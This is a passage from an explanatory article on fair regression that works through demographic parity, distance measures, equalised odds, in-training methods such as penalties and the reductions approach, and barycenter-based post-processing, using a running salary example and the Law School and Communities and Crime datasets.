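# Post-processing and in-training methods for fair regression, and the trade-offs between them

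## What does it mean for a model that predicts numbers to be fair, and where can one intervene?

Fair regression is a branch of machine learning that tries to keep numerical predictions, such as salaries, exam grades, insurance premiums or crime rates, from differing systematically between social groups. Most research on fairness in machine learning has looked at classification instead, where the output is a category, usually yes or no. But Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019) observed in *Fair Regression* that people who decide on loans, jobs and university places work with scores, and that they often resist tools that recommend a decision because such tools limit their autonomy. Somebody then applies a cutoff to the score or weighs it against other factors, and the model's builders may never learn how.

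A regression model learns from past cases. Each case has features x (a candidate's education and experience, say), a target y (the salary that person earns) and a sensitive attribute, which is the group membership, such as race or gender, with respect to which the predictions should be fair. The model f turns the features into a prediction f(x). The usual measure of its accuracy is the mean squared error, or MSE, over n test cases that played no part in training:

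MSE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

Because MSE squares each error, one error of 10 adds as much to the total as a hundred errors of 1. A base model is trained only to minimize MSE. With enough data, it comes close to predicting the average target among people with the same features, so if one group earns less in the training data, the model will usually predict lower earnings for that group. Removing the sensitive attribute from the features does not fix this, as Xi and Yu note in *FairReweighing* (2025), because other features act as proxies for it.

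*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) lists three places to intervene: the training data, the learning algorithm and the model's predictions. Pre-processing methods change the data, for instance by giving some training cases more weight than others. In-training methods (also called in-processing) change the objective, the constraints or the procedure by which the model learns; a simple one adds a penalty for unfairness to the MSE. Post-processing methods adjust the trained model's predictions, so they also work on a model already in use or one whose training the user does not control. Many post-processing methods are group-aware, meaning that they need to know each person's group at the moment of prediction, but some in-training and post-processing methods are group-blind and do not need this information.

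### Demographic parity

Suppose a model predicts salaries, in thousands, for two groups of three people. It predicts 20, 30 and 40 for group A, and 30, 45 and 60 for group B. The average predictions are 30 and 45, so the mean gap is 15.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, is the condition that the whole distribution of predictions is the same in every group. The standard way to write it uses the cumulative distribution function F(t), the share of a group whose prediction is at most t. Parity holds if

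F_A(t) = F_B(t) for every value of t,

which is the same as saying that the prediction is statistically independent of the sensitive attribute. The salary example fails this at every value from 20 up to 60:

| Salary t | Share of A at or below t | Share of B at or below t | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 30 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 40 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 45 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
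| 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a yes/no output and two groups, parity is a single equation that sets the groups' shares of yes answers equal. With a numeric output, there is one equation for each possible threshold t, so there are infinitely many. This causes little difficulty on a finite test set, because the two groups' curves can only step at values that occur as predictions. It is a problem in training, where the predictions move as the model changes. Agarwal and colleagues call the uncountable set of constraints the main obstacle to fair regression under parity, and they avoid it by restricting predictions to a grid of values.

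If a score satisfies demographic parity, so does every yes/no rule made by applying a cutoff to it. Without parity, the gap between groups can depend on the cutoff. Suppose an employer interviews everyone with a predicted salary above 35. This selects one third of A and two thirds of B. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's, but A's rate is only 50% of B's. With a cutoff of 25 the ratio rises to 67%, which is still too low, and with a cutoff of 15 everyone passes, so the rates are equal. An auditor who checks one cutoff therefore learns little about the others.

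### How far from parity?

Models rarely meet the condition exactly, so researchers need a distance. The most common is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, or KS distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative curves:

KS = max over t of |F_A(t) − F_B(t)|

It runs from 0, which means demographic parity, to 1. In the example it is 2/3, the gap at a salary of 40. With more than two groups, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, take the largest value over all pairs of groups. Agarwal and colleagues instead compare each group with the whole population. With two groups of equal size, this halves the value, so the example would give 1/3. Readers comparing figures from the two papers have to correct for this difference.

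The KS distance measures the gap between the shares of each group that fall below a given prediction, not the size of the gap in dollars. If a model predicted 37.5 for everyone in A and 37.6 for everyone in B, the KS distance would be 1, the worst possible value, even though the predictions differ by only a hundred dollars. But raising the prediction for the best-paid member of B from 60 to 600 would leave the distance at 2/3.

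Wasserstein distance measures how far the values of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. In general that means searching over all ways of pairing the two sets of values for the cheapest. For single numbers the search is unnecessary, as Wang, Zhang and Wong explain in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026): the best pairing matches values of equal rank, lowest with lowest and highest with highest. If Q(u) is the prediction at rank u within a group (u = 0.5 is the median), the distance of order p is

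W_p = ( ∫ |Q_A(u) − Q_B(u)|^p du )^(1/p)

In the example, the gaps at equal rank are 10, 15 and 20. The order-1 distance is their average, 15. The order-2 distance is their root mean square, about 15.5, and is the natural choice when accuracy is measured by squared error. The limiting case, W_∞, is the largest gap, 20. All three distances are in thousands of salary, so a tolerance is easy to state in ordinary terms, such as a difference of no more than 5,000 between the groups at any rank.

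The order-2 Wasserstein distance also defines a compromise between the groups' distributions, called their barycenter. This is the distribution with the smallest average squared distance to the groups' distributions, with each group weighted by its share of the population. Chzhen and colleagues proved that the predictions of the most accurate predictor with exact parity have this distribution, provided that the predictor may use the sensitive attribute and the base predictions have no ties. In the example, the barycenter would be at 25, 37.5 and 50.

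Exact parity often reduces accuracy more than people are willing to accept. Wang and colleagues consider it too restrictive for many regression problems and instead limit the distance between groups. One can trace the fairness–accuracy frontier, the set of best achievable combinations of prediction error and unfairness, by gradually tightening such a limit and recording the lowest achievable error at each setting. The shape of the frontier depends on which distance is used to measure unfairness.

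### Equal averages and bounded errors

Mean parity is a weaker requirement, that only the average prediction be the same in every group. In the example, adding 7.5 to every prediction in A and subtracting 7.5 from every prediction in B is enough to achieve it. The predictions become 27.5, 37.5 and 47.5 in A and 22.5, 37.5 and 52.5 in B, so both groups average 37.5. The KS distance falls from 2/3 to 1/3 and the order-2 Wasserstein distance from about 15.5 to about 4.1, but neither reaches zero because B's predictions are still more spread out. An employer with a cutoff of 50 would pick one person from B and none from A. A cutoff of 25 would instead favor A, since everyone in A would pass and one person in B would not.

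There are decent reasons to equalize only the group averages. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, argue that when the concern is a systematic difference in averages, as it may be with credit scores or salary recommendations, full parity also constrains the spread, tails and shape of the predictions, which may reduce accuracy without addressing that concern any better. They measure the violation by the variance of the groups' average predictions, which is 56.25 for the original salaries and 0 after the shift. The same measure works when the sensitive attribute is continuous, such as age, and there are no groups to compare. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) adds that criteria based on averages are widely used and generally easier to interpret, but can miss differences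 elsewhere in the distribution. Whether those differences matter depends on how the predictions are used. Equal average predictions mean equal average pay if the predictions set pay directly, but they guarantee very little about the share of each group that would pass a cutoff.

Bounded group loss concerns errors, and the level of the predictions does not enter into it. The requirement is that the average loss within each group stay below a set level ζ:

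E[loss(y, f(x)) | group] ≤ ζ for every group

If the model misses every salary in A by 2 and every salary in B by 6, the squared errors are 4 and 36. A bound of 40 on each group's error then holds for both groups, while a bound of 25 fails for B. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a bound, unlike a rule of equal errors, gives no reason to make predictions for A worse just to match B. If no available model can meet the bound for B, they treat that as a useful sign that the model needs more data on group B or features that are more informative about its members. Demographic parity, by contrast, can always be attained by predicting the same number for everybody.

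### Why equalised odds is harder to state

In classification, the main alternative to demographic parity is equalised odds, also known as separation. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defined it as independence between the prediction and the sensitive attribute given the true outcome, so group membership may affect the prediction only through the outcome. For a yes/no target and two groups, this means two equations: equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.

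For salaries, this criterion would require that predictions have the same distribution in A and B among people who actually earn 40, and likewise among those who earn 41 or 41.35. Each possible salary requires comparing two whole distributions, but in a real dataset a salary may occur only once, so there is nobody to compare that person with. *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (Steinberg et al., 2020) addresses this problem with auxiliary classifiers that predict a person's group. If a classifier does better with both the model's prediction and the true outcome than with the true outcome alone, the model violates the criterion. According to *Comparative Separation* (2026), the auxiliary models can add their own errors and biases to the measurement.

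Part of the difficulty is that conditional independence cannot be tested without further assumptions, as Shah and Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (2018). If a test keeps its false alarms below a fixed rate for every continuous distribution, it will detect real violations no more often than that rate. This limit does not apply to plain independence, or when the conditioning variable is discrete, as *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) notes. Sutherland found in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (2026) that requiring false-alarm control only in the limit, for each distribution separately, helps somewhat but still leaves violations that a given test will almost never catch.

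Equalised odds is also hard to attain. Tang and Zhang (2022) showed in *Attainability and Optimality* that in regression, a predictor that always gives the same output for the same input can satisfy it only under rather restrictive conditions on the data, whatever the sample size. A randomised predictor can satisfy it under mild conditions, but because its output depends partly on chance, it may give the same person different predictions on different runs.

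### The quarrel over demographic parity

Critics of demographic parity first object that its definition leaves out y. Suppose the six people earn exactly the predicted 20, 30, 40 and 30, 45, 60. The model then makes no errors but still has a KS distance of 2/3, and it can reach parity only if some of its predictions are made wrong. This is Xi and Yu's main reason for preferring equalised odds, which a perfect predictor always satisfies. They also complain that parity promotes laziness, because it would hold even if one predicted carefully for group B and assigned the same set of numbers at random in group A.

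Defenders reply that the recorded outcome may be the product of discrimination. Chzhen and colleagues, who explain their method with predicted salaries, note that the market salary might be discriminatory, in which case a model that reproduces it perfectly also reproduces the discrimination. Tang and Zhang work on equalised odds but accept that conditioning on the target makes sense only if one treats the recorded target as unbiased. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) likewise warns that separation could perpetuate bias already in the target. Xi and Yu explicitly assume that labels are accurate and fair, and leave it to experts in each field to check.

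The two sides disagree more about how far to trust y than about fairness, and no measure computed from the same records can settle that. The case for parity is stronger when y is a salary, which past employers set, than when y is a quantity that an instrument measures the same way for everyone.

### Law School and Communities and Crime

Two datasets recur throughout the experiments. Both are built from 1990s data, and Generali Lince and colleagues were still using them as benchmarks in 2026.

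The Law School dataset comes from a study of bar passage that the US Law School Admission Council began in 1991. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) describes a version with 20,798 students from 163 law schools, 84% of them white; the versions in Agarwal et al. and Chzhen et al. both have 20,649. These two papers predict the student's grade point average on a scale from 0 to 1 and use race, white or non-white, as the sensitive attribute. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) instead predicts the first-year average and compares Black with white students, and some researchers use gender as the sensitive attribute.

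Communities and Crime covers 1,994 communities in the United States. It combines the 1990 census with a 1990 survey of police departments and FBI crime figures for 1995. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), its makers wanted it for a software tool to support police work. The target is the number of violent crimes per 100,000 inhabitants, again scaled from 0 to 1. Each row describes a community rather than a person, so the groups are two kinds of community, and parity means that predicted crime rates have the same distribution in both.

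Which kinds, though, varies from study to study:

- Chzhen and colleagues split the communities by the percentage of Black residents into 970 with a mean crime rate of 0.35 and 1,024 with a mean of 0.13.
- The dataset survey reports a common cut at 0.06 on the variable for the Black share of the population, which gives 1,038 and 956.
- Agarwal and colleagues go by whether most residents are white.
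- Steinberg and colleagues count a community as protected if more than half of its residents are Black.
- *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) has 219 protected communities and 1,775 others.
- Petrulionyte and colleagues form no groups at all and use ten continuous demographic variables.

KS distances on the crime data can therefore be compared only within the same study. The two datasets also differ in how much unfairness there is to correct. In Chzhen and colleagues' experiments, base models had KS distances between 0.45 and 0.55 on the crime data but only between 0.09 and 0.15 on Law School. With less to correct on Law School, the fairness methods they compared were harder to tell apart.

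## How do in-training methods build fairness into the model?

An in-training method changes the problem that training solves. A penalty adds a measure of unfairness, multiplied by a weight λ, to the prediction error, and training minimizes the sum. A constraint leaves the error unchanged but excludes every model whose unfairness exceeds a set limit. The difficulty of the new problem depends mostly on the measure of unfairness. It is easy to train a model, at least a linear one, to have equal average predictions across groups, but it is hard to train one to have equal distributions of predictions.

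### Linear models and the mean gap

A linear model predicts with a weighted sum of the features, w·x. Its mean gap is therefore w·d, where d lists the difference between the groups' averages on each feature. If experience is the only feature, A averages 4 years and B averages 7, and the model pays 5 (thousand) per year, the gap is 5 × 3 = 15. One can penalize its square:

minimize (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ (w·d)²

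Both terms are quadratic in w, so the objective is convex, and any minimum that training finds is a global minimum.

The earlier salary example (20, 30 and 40 in group A; 30, 45 and 60 in group B) shows the effect of λ. If the model is allowed to use group membership, it can narrow the gap with the least added error by raising every prediction in A by one amount and lowering every prediction in B by the same amount. The gap that minimizes the objective is 15/(1 + 4λ).

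| λ | Shift | Mean gap | Added MSE | KS distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 0.25 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 14.1 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 36 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 7.1 | 0.7 | 51.0 | 1/3 |
| ∞ | 7.5 | 0 | 56.25 | 1/3 |

Closing the first half of the gap adds 14 to the MSE, and closing the second half adds another 42. The KS distance stops improving early because the penalty affects only the averages. Penalties are also inconvenient in practice because λ has no meaning in salary terms. Someone who wants a gap of at most 5 has to search for the right weight (0.5 in the table), whereas a constraint can set that limit directly. In a convex problem like this one, penalties and constraints lead to the same set of models.

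A group-blind linear model has fewer ways to close the gap. If experience is its only feature, it can do so only by setting the weight to zero and predicting the same salary for everyone. If we add a second feature, hours of training, on which A averages one hour more than B, the model can also close the gap by giving an hour of training three times the weight of a year of experience, regardless of what either is really worth.

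With two groups, the covariance between the prediction and group membership is the gap between the groups' average predictions times p(1 − p), where p is one group's share of the population, so equal averages and zero correlation are the same condition. Agarwal and colleagues place the early linear methods of Calders and colleagues (2013), Johnson, Foster and Stine (2016) and Komiyama and colleagues (2018) among the methods that use this kind of condition. Each imposes a few conditions, such as zero correlation, and has its own least-squares algorithm.

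Zero correlation is much weaker than independence. The last row of the table has zero correlation but a KS distance of 1/3. The difference can be even larger with a continuous attribute. For example, a model's predictions may be uncorrelated with age even if it predicts low salaries for the young and the old and high salaries for people in between.

Komiyama and colleagues limited the share of the variance in the predictions that the sensitive attributes explain. In the salary example, that share is 34%. Reducing it to 10%, with the spread within each group unchanged, requires narrowing the gap between the groups from 15 to about 7. The resulting optimization problem is not convex in its original form. Scutari (2025), in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty*, presents a simpler method with the same aim. It first removes from every other feature the part that the sensitive attribute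 can predict, so that any linear effect of the attribute must pass through its own coefficient. It then applies a ridge penalty, λ times the squared coefficient, to that coefficient alone. With two equal groups, this is the same penalty as in the table, in different units.

Berk and colleagues (2017) instead compared pairs of people, one from each group, and gave a pair more weight the closer their actual outcomes were. Their individual version penalizes the squared difference in predictions for each pair. Their group version squares the average difference, so a pair that favors A can cancel out a pair that favors B. Both penalties are convex, but neither is designed to achieve demographic parity; they are closer to equalised odds. For example, suppose the six predictions are also the true salaries and only pairs with equal salaries count. The only such pair is the two people who earn 30.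 Their predictions are equal, so the penalty is zero even though the mean gap is 15.

Mean-gap penalties also work outside linear models. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) adds one to gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The penalty applies to the difference between groups in average predicted probability. Petrulionyte and colleagues train nonlinear regression models directly for mean parity.

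### Penalties on dependence, and adversaries

To make distributions equal, and not only averages, a penalty must account for any kind of dependence between the prediction and the group. One way is to require that many functions of the prediction, such as its square and cube, have zero correlation with the group. In the last row of the table, the average squared prediction is 1,473 in A and 1,556 in B, so a penalty on the square would reflect the difference in spread, which the mean gap does not. Kernel methods apply the zero-correlation requirement to a very large family of functions without computing each one. Agarwal and colleagues credit Pérez-Suay and colleagues (2017) with a version that can capture full independence, but note that it works only for least squares and one particular class of models.

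Another measure is mutual information, or how much knowing a prediction reduces uncertainty about the person's group. It is zero exactly when prediction and group are independent. *The more the merrier* (2025), which compares fairness methods for credit scoring, describes a logistic regression with a mutual information penalty scaled by a weight η. Mutual information is simple to calculate for a yes/no output. For a numeric prediction, one first has to estimate the prediction's distribution in each group, and the penalty's accuracy depends on that estimate.

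Adversarial training avoids choosing a formula for dependence. One trains a second network, called the adversary, to guess the group from the prediction, and at the same time trains the first network to predict y well and make the adversary fail. As *The more the merrier* gives it, again for classifiers, each training step moves the first network's weights a little way against

∇L − proj(∇L) − α∇L_A

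Here L is the prediction loss, L_A is the adversary's loss, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in weight space in which a loss rises fastest. The first term alone would give ordinary training. The second term, the projection of ∇L onto ∇L_A, removes any part of the step that affects the adversary's loss, so that learning to predict y does not also help the adversary. The third term increases the adversary's loss, and α controls how strongly.

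If the best possible adversary predicts the group no better than guessing from the groups' shares of the population, the prediction is independent of the group. A real adversary gives weaker assurance, since it may be too small or too briefly trained to detect a dependence. For example, a linear adversary would miss the dependence in the last row of the table, but one that also uses the square of the prediction would detect that predictions far from the middle tend to come from B. The two networks also train against each other's changing outputs, which can make the results unstable.

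### Why equal distributions are hard to train for

The set of models that satisfy demographic parity is not convex, so the straight path from one fair model to another can pass through unfair ones. For example, if groups A and B have two people each, one model might predict 20 and 40 in both groups. A second model might make the same predictions for B but swap the two in A, to 40 and 20. Both models satisfy demographic parity exactly. The model halfway between them, which for linear models comes from averaging the weights, predicts 30 and 30 in A but 20 and 40 in B, and has a KS distance of 1/2. Training that moves in small steps may therefore get stuck at a poor solution. Requiring only equal group averages avoids this problem, and all three models in the example average 30 in both groups.

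A second difficulty is that the KS distance has no slope for gradient methods to follow. It compares the share of each group above a cutoff, and that share is an average of indicators, each 1 if the prediction is above the cutoff and 0 if not. An indicator is flat except for one jump, so the KS distance also changes only in jumps. Shifting the six salaries by 2.4 leaves it at 2/3, shifting them by 2.5 cuts it to 1/3, and going on to 7.5 changes nothing more.

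Constraint-based methods for neural networks also have difficulty with demographic parity, because its indicator function is neither convex nor differentiable. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) puts fairness constraints into a layer of the network so that they hold both in training and in use, but the layer needs constraints that are convex and differentiable. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes constraints on rates like those in demographic parity as non-convex, non-smooth and large in scale.

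Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024) state in *Fair and Accurate Regression* that the problem is NP-hard for linear regression, even with a single cutoff and with prediction error left out. This means that no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently.

In-training methods usually replace the indicator, which records whether a prediction is above the cutoff, with a smoother function called a surrogate. The simplest surrogate is the prediction itself. With this surrogate, the difference between the groups' shares above the cutoff becomes the difference between their average predictions, so training enforces mean parity instead. Other surrogates use curves that approximate the indicator's jump more closely. Deza and colleagues consider many of them too loose to produce fair models. In a small example with two features, the surrogates they tested put the best model close to w = 0, which is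 perfectly fair but ignores the features.

One can also keep the constraint and choose how strictly to apply it. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) trained classifiers on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and reoffending, once with the groups' rates set exactly equal and once with a tolerance. Exact equality gave the lowest disparity, about the same as a tolerance of 0.0001, and avoided the need to choose a tolerance. This result is encouraging, but the classifiers' output was yes or no, so each group had only one rate to match.

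### The reduction: a game with prices

Agarwal and colleagues proposed a method in 2019 that turns fair regression into a series of ordinary learning problems, which is why they call it a reduction. It starts from a constrained problem, with y and the predictions scaled to run from 0 to 1:

minimize E[loss(y, f(x))]
subject to |γ_{a,z}(f)| ≤ ε_a for every group a and threshold z,
where γ_{a,z}(f) = P(f(x) ≥ z | group a) − P(f(x) ≥ z)

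The quantity γ is the difference between the share of group a's predictions at or above the threshold z and the same share for the whole population. The slack ε_a is the largest difference allowed. With a slack of 0.05, the two shares may differ by up to five percentage points at any threshold, and with a slack of 0 the model must meet parity exactly. The thresholds come from a grid.

The next step puts a price on every violation. Each constraint gets two prices, λ⁺ for a share that is too high and λ⁻ for one that is too low, and the objective becomes the Lagrangian:

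L(Q, λ) = loss(Q) + Σ [ λ⁺_{a,z} (γ_{a,z}(Q) − ε_a) + λ⁻_{a,z} (−γ_{a,z}(Q) − ε_a) ]

The Lagrange multipliers on the fairness constraints play the same role as the penalty weight in the linear case, but there are two for each group and threshold, and a game between a learner and an opponent sets them, so nobody has to choose them by hand. The learner picks Q, a probability distribution over models, to minimize L, while the opponent sets the multipliers, which can total at most C, to maximize L. If Q violates a constraint, the opponent can assign all of C to its multiplier, so the learner has to keep violations small.

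The algorithm plays this game in rounds:

1. It raises the price of each constraint that the latest model violated by more than the slack, and lowers the rest. The changes are multiplicative, so the price of a constraint that stays violated grows quickly.
2. It calls an ordinary learner to find the single model that does best at the current prices.
3. It adds that model to the collection and checks whether either player could still gain more than a small amount ν by choosing differently. If neither could, it stops.

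The second step gives the method its name, because the learning algorithm needs no built-in fairness rules. In the fastest version, the method calculates a new target for each person, the value that minimizes error plus fairness penalties, and then fits a standard least-squares model to the new targets.

If the six salaries from the earlier example are also the true ones, only one person in A earns at least 35, against two in B. Training then rewards predictions of at least 35 in A and penalizes them in B. For the person in A who earns 30, a prediction of 35 adds a squared error of 25, so the target moves up to 35 once the reward passes 25. Moving the person who earns 20 up to 35 would take a reward of more than 225, and moving the person in B who earns 45 below 35 would take a penalty of about 100. The first target to change is therefore the one that adds the least error, and this makes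 the shares at or above 35 equal. Each of the other thresholds has its own rewards and penalties. Above 40 there is still nobody in A and two people in B, so the rewards and penalties there keep rising.

The result is the whole collection of models, used as a randomised predictor: each prediction comes from a model drawn at random. Randomising avoids the problem with convexity. If the two fair models for four people are equally likely to be drawn, half of each group gets 20 and half gets 40 in either case, so parity holds. In general, a randomised predictor's violation is at most the average violation of its models. Averaging the models' predictions instead would give a squared error at least as low, but it can break parity, as the halfway model did.

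Agarwal and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the result's expected loss is at most slightly higher than that of the best lottery with the required fairness, and its violations exceed the slack by at most a small amount. For typical model classes, both margins shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples. The margin for violations depends on the number of examples in the group concerned, so a group with 100 members in the training data gets a guarantee about ten times looser than a group with 10,000. Unlike a zero-correlation constraint, this method controls the entire distribution of predictions, and the guarantees hold on new data from the same source.

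The guarantee has two weak points. First, it assumes that the learner in the second step finds the best model every time, but the least-squares version with new targets is a heuristic, as its inventors acknowledge. Second, the worst-case number of rounds is very large. Violations on the training data may exceed the slack by up to (2 + 2ν)/C, so keeping that excess near 0.02 requires a C of about 100. With ν at 0.01, two groups and 40 thresholds, the bound is then about 8 billion rounds. Practical runs must have needed far fewer, but the theory does not explain why. *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (2024) criticizes the algorithm for being inefficient by its own theory and for relying on perfect solutions to its subproblems, but still calls it the apparent gold standard for in-training fair regression.

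### Bounded group loss

The second algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues handles bounded group loss, which caps the average error in each group. The game is the same, with one price per group instead of two for every threshold. No grid is necessary, because the constraints use the same loss as the objective. The learner's task at given prices is ordinary regression with weights, in which each example counts for

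1/n + λ_a/n_a

where n_a is the number of examples from group a. A group whose error is too high gets a higher price, its members weigh more, and the next model fits them better.

Suppose 80% of people are in group A and earn 10, 20% are in group B and earn 20, and the features do not distinguish between them. The base model predicts 12 for everyone, with squared errors of 4 in A and 64 in B. If a constraint limits B's error to 36, the prediction must rise to 14. A Lagrange multiplier of 1/3 on that constraint produces this prediction by giving each member of B 2.67 times as much weight in the loss as before. A's error rises from 4 to 16, and the overall MSE rises from 16 to 20.

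No weighting of the two groups can bring both errors below 25, the value they share when the prediction is 15. If the limit is set at 20, the algorithm reports that it found no solution. A feature that distinguished the two groups would allow both errors to fall to zero. Reweighting helps when a single model covers groups with different patterns and fits the smaller one poorly. When the model already fits each group as well as the features permit, only better features or more data can reduce the errors.

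Adjusting a finished model generally helps even less. The squared error in a group comes from a systematic offset and the scatter around it. If the groups are known, adding a constant to B's predictions removes the offset, which is enough in this example. But if the model has missed something that separates one member of B from another, adjusting its outputs cannot recover that information. Demographic parity depends only on how the predictions are distributed, so it is much better suited to repair after training.

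### Exact optimization

Deza and colleagues keep the indicator instead of approximating it with a surrogate, and they look for a single linear model, whereas the reduction uses many. For every person and every threshold, they add a yes/no variable that equals 1 if the person's prediction is above the threshold. They then pass the problem to a solver for mixed-integer optimization, which handles problems that combine continuous and yes/no variables. With 100 people and 41 thresholds, there are 4,100 of these yes/no variables.

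Solvers of this kind first relax the problem by letting the yes/no variables take fractional values, then use the relaxed solution as a bound to rule out large numbers of combinations. In the obvious formulation, the bound is useless because setting every variable to 1/2 makes the groups look identical without increasing the error, so the relaxed problem returns the base model as if it were fair. Deza and colleagues tighten the relaxation by tying each variable to the prediction error. On synthetic datasets of 15 to 100 people, this cut the average gap between the first bound and the best solution from 77% to 17%. After at most an hour of computing, the average remaining gap was 5%, compared with 37% for the obvious formulation.

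They still consider it daunting to solve the problem exactly for more than about 100 people. For larger datasets, they recommend solving the relaxed problem, which took a quarter of a second on these small cases, and then improving the solution one coefficient at a time. Unlike solving the problem exactly, this doesn't prove that no better model exists.

They also found that an exact constraint can backfire. When the constraint applies at a single cutoff, the solution tends to leave many predictions right beside it. The counts are equal on the training data, but a slight change in the inputs moves people across the cutoff, so the fairness does not carry over to new cases. Adding artificial cutoffs on both sides kept predictions further from the real one and improved the results on test data.

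*On Enhancing the Explainability and Fairness of Tree Ensembles* (2025) applies mixed-integer optimization to tree ensembles, using a number of yes/no variables that does not grow with the number of observations. It reports much fairer versions of random forests without increased misclassification, though this result also concerns classification. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, object that numerical approaches such as Deza and colleagues' can need a lot of tuning and often give solutions that are hard to interpret. Their method first derives the form of the best fair predictor and needs no constraint in training.

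### Parity in part of the range

Another recent line of work requires fairness over only part of the ranking. For example, a university may admit its strongest applicants and reject its weakest without much dispute, so a difference between groups matters most near the admission threshold. *Enforcing Fairness Where It Matters* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines partial demographic parity for such cases. It holds when the predictions within a chosen interval of each group's own ranking, such as the top 20% to 40%, have the same distribution in every group.

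In the salary example, partial parity for the top third affects only the person at 40 in A and the person at 60 in B. Moving both to 50 adds 33 to the MSE, while full parity at the barycenter would add about 60. Predictions for the lower two thirds of each group don't change, so the differences between the groups remain there.

He and colleagues train for this with a ramp in place of the indicator. The ramp rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 around the threshold:

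σ(x) = max(x + ½, 0) − max(x − ½, 0)

The constraint is the difference of two convex functions and is not itself convex. The algorithm replaces the subtracted function with its tangent at the current model, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats from the new solution. A convex function never lies below its tangent, so subtracting the tangent instead never understates the violation. Any model that satisfies the simplified constraint therefore satisfies the original. The algorithm can start from a model that predicts zero for everyone, which is trivially fair.

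Even the simplified problems are hard to solve exactly, but He and colleagues proved that approximate solutions are enough to reach a nearly stationary point. This is roughly a model that no small permitted change would improve by much, though a larger change might. The number of steps grows with the fourth power of the precision, so halving the error tolerance takes about 16 times as many.

The experiments trained a linear model with access to group membership on income, bank marketing and law school datasets. At every level of partial parity, the method was more accurate than four other in-training methods on all three datasets. Those methods targeted other forms of fairness or used a simple penalty, so some advantage on this measure was to be expected. The definition covers numeric predictions, but all three tasks were binary classification, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about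 squared error in regression. The conference version, *Enforcing Fair Predicted Scores on Intervals of Percentiles by Difference-of-Convex Constraints* (2026), presents the same method under a new title.

Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, apply the same idea to regression, after training. They point out that pay rules often concern a few summary figures. For example, the EU's Pay Transparency Directive and Britain's gender pay gap regulations both require employers to report medians and quartiles. The researchers also warn that somebody has to choose which part of the range counts, and that a poor choice can hide disparities elsewhere. An employer that checks only the middle of the pay scale could meet partial parity and still have nobody from group A among its best-paid staff.

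## How do post-processing methods adjust finished predictions?

When accuracy is measured by squared error and the method may use group membership, a simple post-processing procedure achieves demographic parity. It finds a person's rank among the predictions for their own group, looks up the prediction at that rank in each group, and returns the average, weighted by each group's share of the population. Every group's predictions then follow the barycenter, which Chzhen and colleagues proved is the most accurate way to reach exact parity. *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (2020), by Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, independently derives a similar result that also covers models that predict several numbers at once.

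In the salary example, with two groups of equal size, the recipe gives:

| Rank in group | A before | B before | Both after | Squared change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest | 20 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Middle | 30 | 45 | 37.5 | 56.25 |
| Highest | 40 | 60 | 50 | 100 |

The average squared change is 60.4. If the base model is as accurate as the features permit, the MSE rises by the same amount.

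### The formula, and why it gives a barycenter

Let F_s(t) be the share of group s whose base prediction is at most t, let Q_s(u) be the prediction at rank u in group s, and let p_s be the group's share of the population. The fair prediction for a person with features x in group s is

g(x, s) = Σ_s′ p_s′ · Q_s′(u), where u = F_s(f(x, s))

F_s turns the base prediction into a rank, and the functions Q turn that rank back into salaries, one for each group.

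The proof starts from an ideal base model, which predicts the average outcome among people with the same features and group. No predictor can avoid the error caused by variation around that average, so a fair predictor adds to the MSE only the average squared difference between its predictions and the base model's. The goal is to achieve parity while keeping that difference as small as possible.

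When a group's predictions are moved to a common distribution, their mean squared change is smallest if they keep their order, and it then equals the squared order-2 Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. The best common distribution is therefore the barycenter of the groups' distributions, which can be found one rank at a time. At the middle rank, where the two groups' predictions are 30 and 45, the number q that minimizes (30 − q)² + (45 − q)² is their average, 37.5. The recipe uses averages because it minimizes squared error, and other measures of error lead to other compromises.

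Chzhen and colleagues explain the idea behind the result using pay. They say candidates with the same rank within their groups should receive the same salary. This preserves the order within each group but can change the order between groups. The base model predicted 30 for one person in A and one in B, but the adjustment raises the prediction for the person in A to 37.5 and lowers the other to 25, purely because of their groups. The person in A at 40 moves up to 50 and overtakes the person in B at 45, who moves down to 37.5. Whether these changes are acceptable depends on whether the original gap reflected merit or past discrimination.

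### Who moves, and who pays

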